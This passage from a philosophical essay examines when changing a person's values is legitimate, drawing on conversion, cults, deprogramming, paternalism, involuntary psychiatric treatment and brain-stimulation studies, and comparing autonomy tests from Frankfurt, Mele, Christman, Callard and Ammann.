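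In Paul's version, the Sirens' song permanently changes everyone who hears it, though it sinks no ships. Those who have heard it say that it is beautiful and revealed a deep truth to them, while everyone else thinks it has ruined the listeners' minds so thoroughly that they cannot notice the damage. No neutral observer can decide between them. Ulysses fears that if he listens, ordinary life will never satisfy him again, but he knows that even then he would not regret it.

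If he imagined the song accurately enough to decide whether to listen, he would in a way be hearing it, and it could change him in just the way he fears. He also can't settle the question by asking people who have heard it, because their testimony and their evaluation of their own state, Paul writes, "are not independent of the way they have changed". In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) made the same point with vampires. In her example, all your friends have become vampires and tell you that it is the best thing ever. They may be right, but becoming a vampire might make anyone say so.

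This explains why a religious sceptic might refuse to try worship with an open mind. He is afraid of becoming someone who mistakes poor evidence for good evidence, not of learning something that would convince him as he is now. Paul thinks this fear can be rational, and she calls the result a paradox because a commitment to truth seems to require openness to new evidence.

But anyone can have this fear. A member of a strict group may refuse to read its critics because she fears what reading them would do to her faith, a habit Proast complained about. If the sceptic's refusal is reasonable, hers may be too, and then nobody would ever have to listen to anyone else. Refusing an experience seems more reasonable the less it works by giving reasons, so it seems more reasonable to refuse a week without sleep among strangers than to refuse a book.

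Paul's argument also counts against prior judgements. Ulysses has never heard the song, so his fear of it is poorly informed. The woman who dreads becoming religious does not know what faith is like, just as the convert can no longer judge it by her old standards. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) replies to Paul's related argument about having children that a person can estimate the value of an experience she has never had. That seems right for many experiences, since people who have never been to prison have good reason to expect that they would hate it. But a natural way to make such an estimate is to ask people who have had the experience, and we are unsure how to use converts' answers.

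### Glad either way

Governments face a mild version of the same difficulty. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. One example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. A nudge is supposed to make people better off by their own judgment. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) defends this test against critics who find it empty.

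He thinks most cases are easy. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders, which he is glad to get. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets help him do it. Both men approve of the nudge by a standard they held beforehand.

Mary's case is harder. Her employer enrolls her in a cheap health insurance plan, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. She would also have liked and kept an expensive plan with better cover if her employer had chosen that one. Thomas will be content whether his doctor advises him to have an operation or to go without one. Their later approval cannot show which nudge to choose, because each nudge leads them to prefer the option it favors. Sunstein admits that this is not entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero finally loves Big Brother.

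Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point from insurance plans to life-changing experiences. They say the test gives no unique answer in these cases, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. They think that asking directly about people's welfare might sometimes provide an answer, though there are serious doubts about whether two such different lives can be compared. The comparison would be hard, for example, for a woman who might be content as either a nun or a mother of four. Researchers could measure her health and mood in each life, but they would still have to decide how much value to give to prayer.

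The test of later approval is easy to pass, but it does rule out some changes. A change fails if people dislike it even after it has altered their preferences, as a cafeteria's push to sell salad fails if the customers hate the salad. Sandy Eilers's deprogramming may have passed, and her husband's certainly did not. But even if hers passed, several other changes could have passed too, so the person who chose this one for her needs some other reason for the choice.

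### What is a convert's word worth?

De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, gives the example of Miguel and Catherine, two atheist philosophers who respect each other's judgement. They meet after a year apart, and Catherine mentions that she now believes in God, but she has to catch a plane before she can explain. De Cruz asks whether Miguel should be any less confident in his atheism.

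De Cruz thinks that Catherine's conversion gives new information even to someone who already knew that many intelligent people believe in God, because Catherine shared his education and knew the same arguments, yet changed her mind. But she may have changed it for reasons unrelated to whether God exists, such as new friends or a wish for more discipline in her life. This alone does not discredit her new belief, because her old atheism also came partly from the people around her. De Cruz is suspicious only of influences that give an independent reason to expect error, such as indoctrination and coercion.

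Miguel should therefore write to Catherine and ask for her reasons. De Cruz's model is Augustine in 391, when he was younger and gentler than in *Letter 93*. That year he wrote to his friend Honoratus, whom he had earlier persuaded to join another religion of the time, Manichaeism, and now wanted to persuade to leave it. Honoratus had good reason to wonder why he should trust a man who had been so sure of the opposite. Augustine described his own growing doubts, but he did not offer his conversion as proof. He argued that the Manichaeans' objections to the Bible were weak and that they could not meet their own standard of believing only what reason could establish. Honoratus could check these arguments without converting first.

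A convert's testimony is better used as evidence of what happened to her than as a vote on whether the change was good. When a former member says that her group opened her letters, anyone can judge that by standards they already have. But if she says only that she is glad to be out, they have to ask how likely she would be to say so even if leaving had been bad for her.

Suppose somebody has changed the values of 200 people, and we know by some means other than asking them that 100 of the changes were good and 100 were bad. Most people come to accept what they have become, so suppose also that 90 people approve after a good change and 85 after a bad one. Of the 175 people who approve, 85 would then have been changed for the worse.

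| | After a good change | After a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90 | 85 |
| Regret | 10 | 15 |

Before hearing from someone in this group, we should think her change equally likely to have been good or bad. If she approves of it, she is one of 175 people who do, 90 of whom changed for the better, so the chance that her change was good rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. If she regrets it, she is one of 25 people who do, 15 of whom changed for the worse, so the chance that her change was bad rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Regret is much more informative than approval because it is rarer and is 50 per cent more common after bad changes than after good ones.

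More witnesses do not help much, so the vampires' unanimous praise is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a group changes all its members in the same way, and we want to know whether the change is good for people. If ten members all say they are glad, the chance that it is good rises only to about 64 per cent, even if each answer is separate evidence. If nine are glad and one regrets it, the chance falls to 53 per cent.

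The result depends on 85 per cent of people approving after a bad change. If only 30 per cent did, one person's approval would raise the chance that her change was good to 75 per cent. The lower figure is probably more accurate for giving up smoking, because someone who feels worse after giving up still has the standards that would lead her to complain. Approval is therefore good evidence only when the change leaves people able and willing to disapprove of it.

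Regret can be unreliable in the same way as approval. Some of the bitterness of deprogrammed members, for example, may come from the deprogramming. Regret that someone has worked to produce should be discounted as much as approval produced that way.

### Consent that comes afterwards

Some philosophers think that later approval can justify what someone did without permission. Rosemary Carter defended this view in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She held that people have a right to run their own lives and can give up part of it by consenting to interference. This consent ordinarily comes first, but Carter argued that it can also come later, so interfering with someone for their own good may be justified because they will agree to it afterwards. She did not count agreement that the interference had manufactured, as brainwashing would.

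It's not clear that later approval adds anything to the justification for an intervention, even in small cases, where the idea that it does is attractive. Suppose a man at a party is too drunk to drive, and his friend hides his car keys. The man is furious that night and thankful in the morning. It would be odd to insist that the friend had wronged him. But the man also cared about staying alive while he was sober the day before, and the friend could have predicted his thanks from that. When he consents in the morning, he seems to be expressing what he had always wanted.

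Someone who consents to an act afterwards may also be forgiving it, which doesn't justify it. If a woman says she doesn't mind that her sister read her diary, she gives up her complaint, and it would be officious for anyone else to press it. But her sister still shouldn't have read the diary, and had no way of knowing that she would be forgiven. Many grateful converts and former captives likewise seem to have forgiven whoever changed them, as they are entitled to do, rather than shown that the change was justified.

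Carter's exception for manufactured consent is harder to apply when the interference changes someone's central values. The person then approves by values she has because of the interference, so in one sense every such approval is manufactured. If that disqualifies it, later consent can never justify a wholesale value change that somebody induced. Otherwise, we need a standard other than the approval itself for deciding which ways of producing approval are acceptable.

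Psychiatrists rely on a version of Carter's idea and have tested it on patients. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank-you theory" of involuntary treatment. He would allow doctors to treat a patient against her will if they had reliably diagnosed a severe illness, she faced major distress without treatment, an effective treatment was available, her illness made her refuse it, and a reasonable person would accept it. Stone expected a patient treated on these terms to be grateful once she recovered.

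In a study published in 2010, Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed more than 2,300 people in 11 European countries within a week of their involuntary admission to hospital. After one month, between 39 and 71 per cent of patients, depending on the country, thought the admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46 to 86 per cent. In an earlier study of patients in England, published by Priebe and colleagues in 2009, only 40 per cent of those interviewed after a year thought their original admission had been justified. Many patients dropped out of both studies, including about half of those first interviewed in the English one, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

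Patients can come to think that their admission to hospital was right without being grateful for it. In 1999, William Gardner and colleagues reported on American patients who had said on admission that they did not need to be in hospital. About half later decided that they had needed it, but they still felt that they had been coerced and did not seem grateful.

These figures count against justifying every admission by the patient's later approval, because a great many patients never approve. But they also make approval more informative when patients do give it. In the English study, if patients approved of good admissions at least as often as bad ones, they approved of at most 40 per cent of the bad ones, far below the 85 per cent in the invented example. Hospital treatment evidently leaves people able to say that it should not have happened.

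Another reason to treat patients' gratitude differently from converts' is that many people with a psychotic illness had settled values before it began, and treatment aims to let them live by those values again, as with the man with the fever. Stone's conditions also provide most of the justification for treatment. Doctors can check all of them before they treat anyone, and none requires the patient's thanks. A patient's lasting anger therefore does not show that the doctors acted wrongly if the conditions were met, nor would gratitude excuse treatment that failed to meet them.

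### "You'll be glad I did it"

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the American philosopher Elizabeth Harman shows that this reasoning can go wrong even when the prediction is correct and the later gladness is reasonable. Her main example adapts another of Parfit's. A teenage girl is thinking of having a baby now, though she could give a child a much better start if she waited some years. She should wait, even though she will love the baby if she has him now and will be glad she did not wait, since waiting would have meant having a different child.

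The girl is later glad because she loves a particular child, and it is reasonable to love him and to prefer a world that contains him. But she has no such reason before he exists. A later preference can therefore be reasonable without showing that the earlier choice was good.

Many converts are in this position. The Unification Church matched members with one another and married them in mass ceremonies. A woman who joined because recruiters lied to her may now have a husband she loves and three children. She can hardly wish she had never met the recruiters without also wishing that her children didn't exist, so she is glad she met them, and this can be explained without a theory of brainwashing. She can also think the recruiters should have told her the truth. Harman's argument shows that these two opinions are consistent. It also has the advantage of rejecting her approval as a defence of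 the recruiters without suggesting that anything is wrong with her mind.

Harman mostly discusses people making choices about their own lives. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) considers people who decide for someone else and defend the decision by saying "you'll be glad I did it". Howard argues that predicted gladness does not by itself make such a decision permissible, because the decision may shape the values the other person later uses to judge it. Future attitudes can still matter, in her view, when they point to something else that already counts in the decision's favour, such as the person's interests.

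Parents of small children also shape someone else's values and hope for thanks later, but they have little choice. If they refuse to influence a child, she will get her first values from other people. An adult convert or detainee already has values and can say what she thinks of the plan to change them. If she objects, someone who tells her "you'll be glad I did it" is asking her to defer to an opinion she does not yet hold, and will hold only if he succeeds in changing her values.

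## What would make the process of change legitimate?

If being glad of a change of values afterwards doesn't justify it, we have to look at how the change came about. Philosophers have proposed several tests that could help, but they devised most of them for other purposes, such as deciding when a desire is a person's own or when it is rational to change one's outlook. A test may therefore work well for its original purpose and still be of little use in judging what missionaries or prison officials do.

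### Wanting the values one has

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people differ from other animals because they can want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, so as to understand them better, without wanting to take it. People can also want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A man might, for example, want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work rather than by his other desires. Frankfurt calls someone who has no second-order volitions, and doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act, a "wanton".

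According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt also thinks that a person acts freely on a desire only if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Applied to conversion, this means that a new value is the convert's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to guide her.

The test separates values from compulsions well. A woman who has left Nichiren Shoshu but still feels driven to chant every morning, and wishes she didn't, has kept a habit and not a value. It is less clear what "identifying" with a desire involves. If it only means admitting that the desire is there, an addict who admits to his craving identifies with it. If it means approving of the desire, a man's bad temper stops being his own whenever he regrets it.

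The bigger difficulty is that the test depends only on what a person wants now. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, describes the objection that manipulated people could pass a test of this kind. A group that has completely won over a recruit will have changed what she wants to want as well as what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that manipulation can taint our judgements about our desires as easily as the desires themselves. If those judgements need a further judgement to support them, that one will need another, and so on without end. Identification is probably necessary for a value to be someone's own, but it is too much like later approval to show that the value arose in an acceptable way.

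### Beth's overnight change

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, invented a case that isolates this problem. Ann is a philosopher who became a workaholic by her own efforts. Beth is just as talented but has a more balanced life. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values overnight with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up to find that she cares about philosophy above everything else. She thinks it over and wholeheartedly approves.

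Ann and Beth now want the same things, and want to want them, so both pass Frankfurt's test. Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own but Beth's new ones are not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values and left her with values she could not practically get rid of. This seems right, and it explains what the dean did wrong without suggesting that hard work is bad.

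Real recruiters have nothing like the dean's technique. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) contrasts Beth's case with the brainwashing that cults attempt, which is slow, imperfect and possible to resist. The German woman whom the early Unification Church pressed to move into its communal house made up her own mind at every step, though always among people who wanted her to say yes. It is hard to say whether they bypassed her judgement or only influenced it. If every influence other than argument counts as bypassing, then friendship does too, and most conversions that sociologists have studied would be illegitimate. But hardly any real case would be illegitimate if only a total replacement of values counted.

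John Christman's test depends less on the technique and more on what the person would think of it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the version that Christman published in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire under three conditions:

1. She did not resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
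2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth was asleep, so she didn't resist. But she liked her old life and would surely have resisted if she had known what the brainwashers were doing, so her change fails the test, as it should. A seeker who converts after years of reading passes it easily.

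The first condition also rules out some changes that seem acceptable. Cottingham argues in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change* that converts typically feel that something demands they change, however much they resist. The writer C. S. Lewis described himself as a dejected and reluctant convert who gave in only after a long struggle, yet nobody had mistreated him. People also resist good arguments out of pride, and it would be odd if their stubbornness made the belief they finally reached less their own.

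Christman's later version, from 2009, avoids this because it depends on whether the person would feel alienated from the value, in the sense of wanting to disown it, if she reflected adequately on how it arose. Lewis would not have felt alienated from his faith, so his conversion passes. In *Autonomous by Default*, Quante (2013) criticizes Christman for replacing identification with this requirement.

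A more serious worry for judging conversions is that the person who reflects has already been changed. The new Beth might well be delighted that the dean saved her years of effort. A Christman supporter would have to say that her reflection is inadequate because the brainwashers distorted it. But then we need to know what distorts reflection before we can use the test, and that is much of what we hoped to learn from it. The test works best where we can identify the distortion without referring to the person's new values, for example when a recruit has hardly slept or doesn't know who her hosts are.

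### Reaching for a value before one has it

Whether a change passes the tests so far depends on the person's attitude to a value she already has. In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who set out to acquire a new one. A student might sign up for a class in classical music because she suspects there is something wonderful in it that she can't yet hear. She doesn't love the music yet, so she can't give a music lover's reasons for going, but she isn't going just to pass an exam or impress her friends either. Callard says the student has a proleptic reason, one that rests on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to appreciate fully later.

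Callard thinks that a student who is trying to love music can change her values rationally and by her own effort. This account improves on choosing between the earlier person's verdict and the later one's, because the student's earlier self already sees dimly why the change might be worth making and knows that her present view of music is inadequate. When she later comes to love music, she has found something she was looking for. A religious seeker who reads, prays and talks with believers for years is in much the same position.

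Aspiration is far too strict a requirement, though. A man who marries into a large family may come to care deeply about children without having tried to, and he has neither done wrong nor been wronged. The requirement can also be too easy to meet, because many of the people whom high-pressure groups attract feel that there must be more to life, and almost any group can claim to be what they were looking for. A recruiter can work on that vague longing as well as a teacher can. A convert may also misremember having had an inkling of the faith, so it would help to know what she said she was looking for before she converted.

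### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann, who is mainly concerned with how AI systems might change people's values, proposes a test for the process of change itself. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert a friend had taken him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, struggles at first, and ends up loving jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to instil it in every member.

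Elsa and Daniel end up with the same value, which is about as harmless as a value can be. If Elsa's change is worse, as it clearly seems to be, the fault must lie in how it happened. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the change herself and whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have gone home at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult exploited her psychology in ways that undermined her ability to leave.

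This is the most useful test for judging other people's conduct. Outsiders can find out whether a recruit could leave the farm or phone her mother, and whether anyone told her who was running the course. The test also allows for degrees, since someone can have more or less control. Ammann presents it as a starting point and accepts that it would rule out some changes with very good results. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

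Being free to leave does little to make the process legitimate if the process removes a recruit's wish to leave, as Zablocki thought some groups manage to do. But we can't require that the recruit keep that wish, because someone who still wants to leave hasn't really converted.

Metz offers a way to tell some of these cases apart. He argues that certain groups teach their members to stop thinking of themselves as people who can make decisions at all, which he calls "unlearning agency". Heaven's Gate gave its members a notebook that specified how to do each task, including how large to make the pancakes. Some of the men later sought castration, and two tossed a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member found no sign of psychosis. In Metz's view, the damage lay in how the members had acquired their beliefs, so we can recognize it without calling the beliefs false,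 and a group could do the same damage while teaching ordinary truths.

This suggests asking whether a recruit can still disagree with the group about small things, plan for herself and trust her own judgement. Someone like Beth could pass this test, because the brainwashers left her able to decide things for herself. Keeping that ability is therefore not enough to make the process legitimate, though losing it is a strong sign that something went wrong. How often groups cause such damage is uncertain, because Metz relies heavily on former members and on researchers who accept some form of the brainwashing theory.

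Not every submission to authority should count as damage. A woman might study a strict religious order for years, live with it on trial, and then vow lifelong obedience. Some philosophers would deny that she is autonomous afterwards, however freely she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that others would treat seriously bad values as a sign that a person lacks autonomy. That would make the legitimacy of a change depend on whether the new values are good, and it is better to judge the two separately. The woman's vow limits her later choices, but she could have stopped at any time while her values were changing.

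### Explaining the old view's failures

Some philosophers look for legitimacy in the relation between the old outlook and the new one. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in a 1977 essay on "epistemological crises" that when a person's understanding of the world breaks down, she needs an account of why the old view once seemed right and why it failed. He thought Galileo's physics did this for the theories before it. Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to moral reasoning. He thought we can't measure outlooks against a neutral standard, but we can sometimes show that moving from one to another is a gain. The move might clear up a confusion or account for something the old view overlooked, and a move back could not be described in the same way.

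Members of the Love Family who complained about their leader's privileges came close to this, because they judged him by the love and unity he had taught them. Anyone who left for that reason could explain what had gone wrong in terms the loyal members accepted.

Nearly every convert has an explanation for why she used to be mistaken. Christians may say that sin had blinded them. Cottingham quotes the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost his Christian faith at about 18 and felt that he had left childhood behind, with "its fantasies and fears". Each account explains the other side's view as a failure, so they cannot both show that the change was a gain. A group can also teach its members that doubt comes from Satan, and deprogrammers can teach them that belief came from mind control.

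Faulkner has a good reply, which distinguishes conversion stories from explanations that rely on a standard shared by the old and new outlooks. Conversion stories only attribute massive error to the old self and say how the error ended. Only explanations that use a shared standard can settle anything between the two outlooks. For example, a believer whose group predicted that the world would end on a certain date can see the date pass and count that as a failure without adopting new values.

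Faulkner thinks that full-blown conversions lack such a standard. In his account, they have three features. A person with the old outlook can neither see what the new one holds true nor reason her way to it. Once she has the new outlook, the old one no longer makes sense to her. And she cannot choose to convert. His main example is Saul, who became known as Paul and whose cares and motives, he says, had no overlap with Paul's.

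That seems exaggerated. Saul persecuted Christians because he wanted to serve the God of Israel, and Paul still served the same God and argued from the same scriptures. If the voice on the road really was Jesus, Saul had made a terrible mistake by his own standards. Many real converts probably keep enough of their old values for MacIntyre and Taylor's test to apply, at least in part.

Faulkner still finds some room for reason where no shared standard exists. His example is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. The Crow had understood courage in terms of battle, where a warrior would plant a stick in the ground and refuse to retreat from it. When they moved onto a reservation, such acts lost their meaning. Plenty Coups had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and came to see courage in listening and learning what his people needed to do to keep their land. He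 could not have worked this out from the warrior's idea of courage. But his old way of life was collapsing, and he could reasonably hope that something recognizably Crow would replace it.

According to Faulkner, such a hope can give someone good reason to take up new practices and see what happens, as Pascal advised unbelievers to attend mass. The practices may lead to belief without the person choosing it, much as lying down in the dark may lead to sleep. This is a persuasive account of how converting can be partly rational, but it does little to show whether the process is legitimate. Pascal's unbeliever goes to mass out of self-interest, and a detainee who wants to go home has just as good a reason to attend deradicalization classes and act as if they had convinced him.

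A new view may explain the old one's failures well even if a person adopted it under force. If captors lock a woman in a house and give her an excellent argument against her group, the argument is as good as it would be anywhere else, but it doesn't justify locking her in.

### Judges who know both sides

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, that one is better. He thought a fool might disagree with Socrates only because the fool knows just his own side of the question. The test extends naturally to ways of life. It has the advantage of favouring neither the earlier nor the later verdict, because a person who joined a faith and one who left it both qualify as judges.

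People who have lived both as believers and as unbelievers disagree about which life is better. Mill faced a similar problem with people who knew the higher pleasures but gave them up for lower ones. He answered that they had probably lost the capacity for the higher ones before they chose. This may be true of some people, but believers and unbelievers can each say it about the other side, so each can again dismiss people who disagree with it. The judges must also still be able to appreciate both lives, and a wholesale change of values may remove that ability.

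Even if they agreed, their agreement would show which life is better, not whether anyone may push a person into it. Elsa's cult would still have treated her badly even if all jazz lovers preferred a life with jazz.

### The tests applied to the five cases

The table assumes that the first four people sincerely hold their new values. For the detainee, even that is uncertain.

| Test | Gradual seeker | Sudden convert | Recruit to a high-pressure group | Deprogrammed former member | Detainee |
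|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: wholeheartedly wants the new values (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if he means it |
| No bypassing of the person's judgement (Mele) | Passes | Seems to fail | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| No rejection of how the values arose (Christman) | Passes | Probably passes | Depends on deception and exhaustion | Fails the 1991 version, may pass the later one | Unclear while he is held |
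| Aspiration towards a value partly grasped (Callard) | Passes | Fails | Passes in part | Fails | Usually fails |
| Ability to slow, stop or redirect the change (Ammann) | Passes | Fails at first | Weakens with time | Fails | Mostly fails |
| New view explains the old one's failures (MacIntyre and Taylor) | Often passes | Disputed | Unclear | May pass | May pass |
| Agreement among people who know both sides (Mill) | None | None | None | None | None |
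| Good reason to be open to the change (Faulkner) | Passes | Fails | Depends on what she knew | Fails | Passes |

Mill's test can't separate the cases, because the judges disagree about all of them. Only the seeker does well on all the other tests. Their results are most mixed for the former member whom deprogrammers confined. She wholeheartedly wants her new values, and her new view may explain why she once believed what she did. But she resisted the change, did not seek it and could not stop it. She passes tests that concern the outlook she ended up with, but clearly fails those that concern how her captors treated her, which matter more for judging the captors.

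The recruit's results are unclear because the term "high-pressure group" covers groups that treat recruits very differently. Her case passes most of the tests about the process if her hosts say who they are, let her sleep and take her home when she asks, but it fails several if they hide their identity for three weeks. We would have to find out how the group treated her, because we can't infer that from her new beliefs.

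The detainee easily passes Faulkner's test because he has a reason to cooperate, but officials created that reason by making his release depend on his cooperation. A person can rationally go along with a process that others had no right to impose. The prospect of release also makes it hard to know whether he identifies with his new views. Officials could remove both problems by basing his release on his conduct and making the classes optional.

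### What Saul's failures mean

Saul's conversion fails three or four of the tests, yet few people call it illegitimate. He did not seek it, and he could not have stopped the light or the voice. But it may not have bypassed his judgement as completely as it seems. Cottingham conjectures that Saul, who had watched the stoning of the martyr Stephen as a young man, repressed his horror at it until he broke under the strain. We cannot check this, but sudden changes may often have causes that developed over a long time.

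A better explanation is that these tests measure how much of a change is the person's own doing, while legitimacy concerns how other people treat him. Suppose one of Jesus's followers had caused the light and the voice by slipping a drug into Saul's water. Saul's experience and later life could have been exactly the same, but most of us would object because somebody had tampered with him. If nobody caused the change, there is nobody to accuse, however little control Saul had over it.

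Believers think God caused Saul's conversion, so for them the change was induced. They could say that God has a right to do this that people lack, or that the voice simply told Saul the truth. Either way, what happened on the road did not settle everything. Saul was blind for several days, and nobody held him prisoner while he thought about what he had heard. A sudden experience is much less troubling if the person can reconsider it afterwards among people who don't all want the same answer.

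Failing a test such as aspiration is no reason to call a change of values illegitimate if no one induced it, but if someone did, the failure is a reason to look closely at what they did.

### Children do not consent

Everyone gets their first values from other people, without consenting to them. If values were legitimate only when freely chosen, hardly anyone would have legitimate values, since even a critical adult judges by standards that go back to her childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any plausible account of basic autonomy must allow that most adults have it. A test of legitimacy that most upbringings fail is therefore too strict.

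Parents who shape a small child's values bypass little, because she has no settled values and little ability to assess them. They also have to treat her as more capable than she is. Strawson, a British philosopher, observed that adults keep shifting between managing children and treating them as responsible people, as "rehearsals" gradually turn into real performances. Faulkner quotes MacIntyre's example of an adult who bribes a clever child with candy to play chess. At first the child has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. With luck she comes to enjoy the skill itself, and then cheating would deprive her of what she wants.

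If an adult bribes a child to play chess and the child comes to value the game, the change seems entirely acceptable. The child gains a new ability, and nothing stops her from giving up chess later. People influence adults in similar ways. Montaigne gave his servant full charge of his purse, hoping that this trust would make the man honest. The servant did not agree to become more honest, but nobody deceived him about the purse, and he could have stolen from it.

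This suggests judging an upbringing partly by where it leads. Good parents pass on their own values, often firmly, but leave the child able to question them. Parents who cut a child off from everyone who thinks differently, and teach her to fear her own doubts, treat her badly even if their values are excellent. Requiring that she find every way of life equally attractive would be too demanding, because no upbringing achieves that.

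Recruiters can't defend what they do by comparing themselves to parents, because the adults they approach already have their own values. Metz describes the worst groups as reversing a moral education, because they take away the confidence in their own decisions that recruits gained from a good upbringing.

### Restoring self-determination by overriding it

Some supporters of deprogramming claimed that detaining a member restored her freedom. They can use Ammann's test to restate this claim by asking why, if self-determination is what matters, we should protect a choice that somebody else produced.

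If Metz is right, some members of some groups have lost much of their ability to decide for themselves. But a deprogrammer still needs evidence that a particular member has lost it, such as evidence that she can no longer make ordinary decisions alone. Many of the people deprogrammers seized could clearly make such decisions.

The deprogrammer also has to use a method that restores the member's ability to choose for herself. Metz reports that people regain their independence by building up some part of life that the group doesn't control. For one member this may be a secret friendship by phone, and for another it may be forbidden music or a safe place to voice doubts. Members make these small choices themselves. A captive who can end her confinement only by agreeing practices giving in to whoever has power over her, a habit the group may already have taught her.

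A simple check on anyone who claims to be restoring another person's self-determination is whether he will accept her decision to return to the group once she has thought it over. An exit counsellor whose client can walk out at any moment has to accept it. Deprogrammers usually counted a return as a failure, and some seized the same person again.

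## What do the precedents imply for changing values by acting on the brain?

Exit counsellors work only by talking, and even Ted Patrick eventually needed his captives to listen to him. A magnetic coil or an implanted electrode can affect a person without any argument. Nobody can convert anyone this way yet, but scientists and doctors have already changed what people say about God and how they behave. These real cases are a firmer basis for argument than the imaginary case of Beth and her brainwashers.

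### Stimulating the brain and asking about God

Holbrook, Izuma and colleagues (2016), in *Neuromodulation of Group Prejudice and Religious Belief*, studied 38 students in Los Angeles. They held a magnetic coil over each student's head for 40 seconds. Nineteen students received full-strength pulses, which reduce activity for about an hour in the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region that helps people notice problems and adjust to them. The other 19 received a sham treatment with very weak pulses. All the students then wrote about their own death, because earlier research suggested that this strengthens religious belief. They also read two essays supposedly by immigrants, one praising the United States and one criticizing it.

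On a scale from 1 to 8, the stimulated students averaged 3.05 for belief in God, angels and Heaven, compared with 4.54 in the sham group. They also rated the critical immigrant more favorably, at 4.10 compared with 2.93. Their belief in the Devil and Hell was not significantly lower.

The researchers asked about belief only after the stimulation, so the sham group may have contained more believers from the start. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the coil reduced the students' faith by a third. If the coil did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the groups about once in 28 such studies. The assignment was also not fully random, because four students who needed stronger pulses than the equipment could deliver went into the sham group. The tasks took about 40 minutes, and the researchers report no later check on what the students believed.

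In *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief*, Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 96 students and better controls. Half received the pulses over a different part of the brain and, separately, half wrote about their morning routine instead of death. Among those who wrote about death, belief in God, angels and Heaven was again lower after stimulation of the frontal region than after stimulation of the other region (4.32 against 5.59). Among those who wrote about their morning, the site of stimulation made almost no difference (4.39 against 4.54).

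The coil may therefore have stopped thoughts of death from briefly raising students' belief, without weakening the belief they already had. This is uncertain, because the effect did not differ significantly between the two writing tasks. The effect on group prejudice did not recur, though this time the critic attacked the students' university rather than their country. The researchers had also excluded devout believers and atheists, so they did not test anyone with strong convictions.

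Other studies also link the brain to such attitudes. *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs* describes patients with damage to another frontal region who reported a closer relationship with God. In *Gender Difference in Gender Bias*, electrical stimulation reduced men's gender stereotypes. But a value guides someone's choices for years. A different answer on a questionnaire half an hour after stimulation is a much smaller change, and an ordinary experience such as attending a funeral might have as large an effect.

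### The patient who chose to be manic

Deep brain stimulation can change people far more. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and a stimulator in the chest, and the current relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old patient whom the stimulation had made manic three years after his operation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. Adjusting the current restored his judgement but made his Parkinson's symptoms much worse.

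Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) report in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that, as the disease progressed, the patient had to choose between being bedridden with a clear mind and, with the stimulator on, moving reasonably well but being disinhibited. The doctors asked him while the stimulator was off, because only then was he competent to decide, and he chose to have it on. Meier and D'Sa (2025) add in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that this meant giving up his competence and living in a psychiatric hospital.

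*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reports that mania is one of the more common of these disorders. Mania isn't necessarily a change of values. A manic man may spend his savings because he can no longer judge what he can afford, not because he has stopped caring about his family. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that a patient who became manic under stimulation might have felt more himself with the current on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it isn't based on anything he said. He may have accepted the mania only because he wanted to be able to move.

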